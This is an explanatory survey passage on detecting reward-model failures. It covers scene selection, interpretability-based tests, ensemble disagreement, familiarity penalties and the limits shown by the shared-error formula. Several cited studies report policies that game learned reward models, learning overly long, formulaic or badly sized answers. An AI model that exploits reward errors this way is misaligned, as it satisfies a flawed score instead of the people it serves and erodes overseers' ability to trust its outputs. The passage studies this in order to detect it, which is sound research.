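Even without an explanation of the reward function, the training data can help a tester choose which scenes to try. A program can list the features that never vary, whose effects the data leave undetermined, and the pairs that always occur together, whose effects the data cannot separate. The tester can then build scenes that vary or separate these features. With twenty features that are each present or absent, there is one empty scene, 20 scenes with a single feature, and 190 with two. These 211 scenes are a tiny share of all possible combinations, but their scores determine the reward completely if no effect depends on three or more features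 at once. Some of the scenes may be impossible, and the tester still has to judge whether the scores are right.

Language has no such list of features. Lee and colleagues propose looking inside the network for concepts it represents in an entangled way, such as profession and gender, and writing test inputs that vary one independently of the other. They acknowledge that researchers would first have to choose a measure of entanglement, and that several explanations may fit the same pattern of failure. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

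Pathmanathan and Huang's search uses the reward model to choose its queries, so it can find failures that a tester would not have thought of. But they do not claim that the repaired reward models are robust to every kind of rewording, so a reward model could still fail on other types of input even if their search finds no failures.

### Disagreement among several rewards as a warning

The main alternative to predicting a failure from an explanation is to train several rewards on the same data and compare their scores. The rewards have to agree on familiar inputs but can differ elsewhere, so disagreement might indicate that an input is unfamiliar. For example, the rewards −20h, −10h − 10d and −30h + 10d agree on the familiar scene but give driving at a lone dog scores of 0, −10 and +10. People can notice this difference without knowing that dogs matter, but only if someone tests a scene with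 a lone dog. The comparison also does not identify the fault or show which reward is right.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found this pattern in reward models for language models. The team pretrained five base models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Their accuracies on familiar data were very similar, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time in two tasks. Disagreement between reward models grew as a policy was trained on one of them. Models that shared their pretraining disagreed less, so ensembles that repeat only the fine-tuning need less compute but give a weaker warning.

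Two reward models can score the same response differently even when they imply the same preferences, because preference data don't determine the constant added to all scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

Averaging the scores from several learned reward functions can prevent some failures as well as reveal them. In a small simulated world, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained new policies from scratch on reward functions that had already been learned. With single reward functions, many of the new policies did much worse than the policy trained alongside the reward function, and some earned almost no reward. With an average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the one trained alongside them. When one reward function mistakenly gives an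 unfamiliar state a high score, averaging tends to reduce the error if the other four don't share it.

When all the reward models in an ensemble share an error, averaging their scores does not remove it, and comparing their scores does not reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every reward model in the ensemble scored an overly long reply highly, even though it did not answer the user. Policies trained on ensembles still learned such habits, including formulaic answers and summaries that were too short or too long, depending on the task.

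Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this limit precise. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is independent for each model. If the models have comparable scales and no other systematic differences, then

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

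The common error does not appear in the first formula, so models can agree more and still be less accurate. For five models with Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.5, the disagreement is 0.4 and the error variance is 4.1. With no common error and Var(u) = 5, the disagreement rises to 4 but the error variance falls to 1.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone are not enough to detect the error that all the models in an ensemble share. If a response's true quality were two points lower and every model's error two points higher, the scores would not change. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a tester's knowledge that dogs matter. An explanation gives the tester something to apply that knowledge to.

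Disagreement among reward models is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data disagreed about responses from an ordinary benchmark, so a useful warning system has to allow for a baseline level of disagreement. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), disagreement among three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09 across three policies, even though the policies' responses were progressively closer to the reward models' training data. This is weak evidence, because three values would fall in a given order by chance one time in six.

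Disagreement may not be a good way to choose queries either. According to Afrin and Shihab, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that asking people about the responses reward models disagreed on most was no better than asking about random ones. The uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to actual error. Eisenstein and colleagues say this may be because all the models in that study started from the same pretrained model.

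Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unfamiliar responses with a single reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network should do this badly on unusual responses, so they use its error as a penalty on the response's score. They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the selected response was correct when a language model wrote 512 responses to each problem.

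| Selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both combined | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped in all three cases, including the two harder sets of problems that the small network had not seen. But on those two sets, discarding the reward model's score and picking the most familiar response worked best. Part of the benefit may come from format, since in one example the penalty demoted a wrong answer that also omitted the required answer format. Because the penalty measures familiarity, not correctness, it could also penalize a correct but unusual response.

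Li and colleagues' single-layer bracket models suggest how disagreement and explanations could complement each other, although they did not test ensembles. Of the 30 models trained without weight decay, 18 used the first-bracket shortcut and the rest followed the equal-count rule. Comparing their answers would expose a conflict on the about 55% of unfamiliar strings that start with a closing bracket, while an explanation of how the models label familiar strings could miss the shortcut. The 60 models trained with weight decay all followed the equal-count rule. If the designers had intended the nesting rule, these models would all be wrong, and comparing them would give no warning. Finding no hierarchical heads would at least have given the designers a reason to test strings that are not nested.
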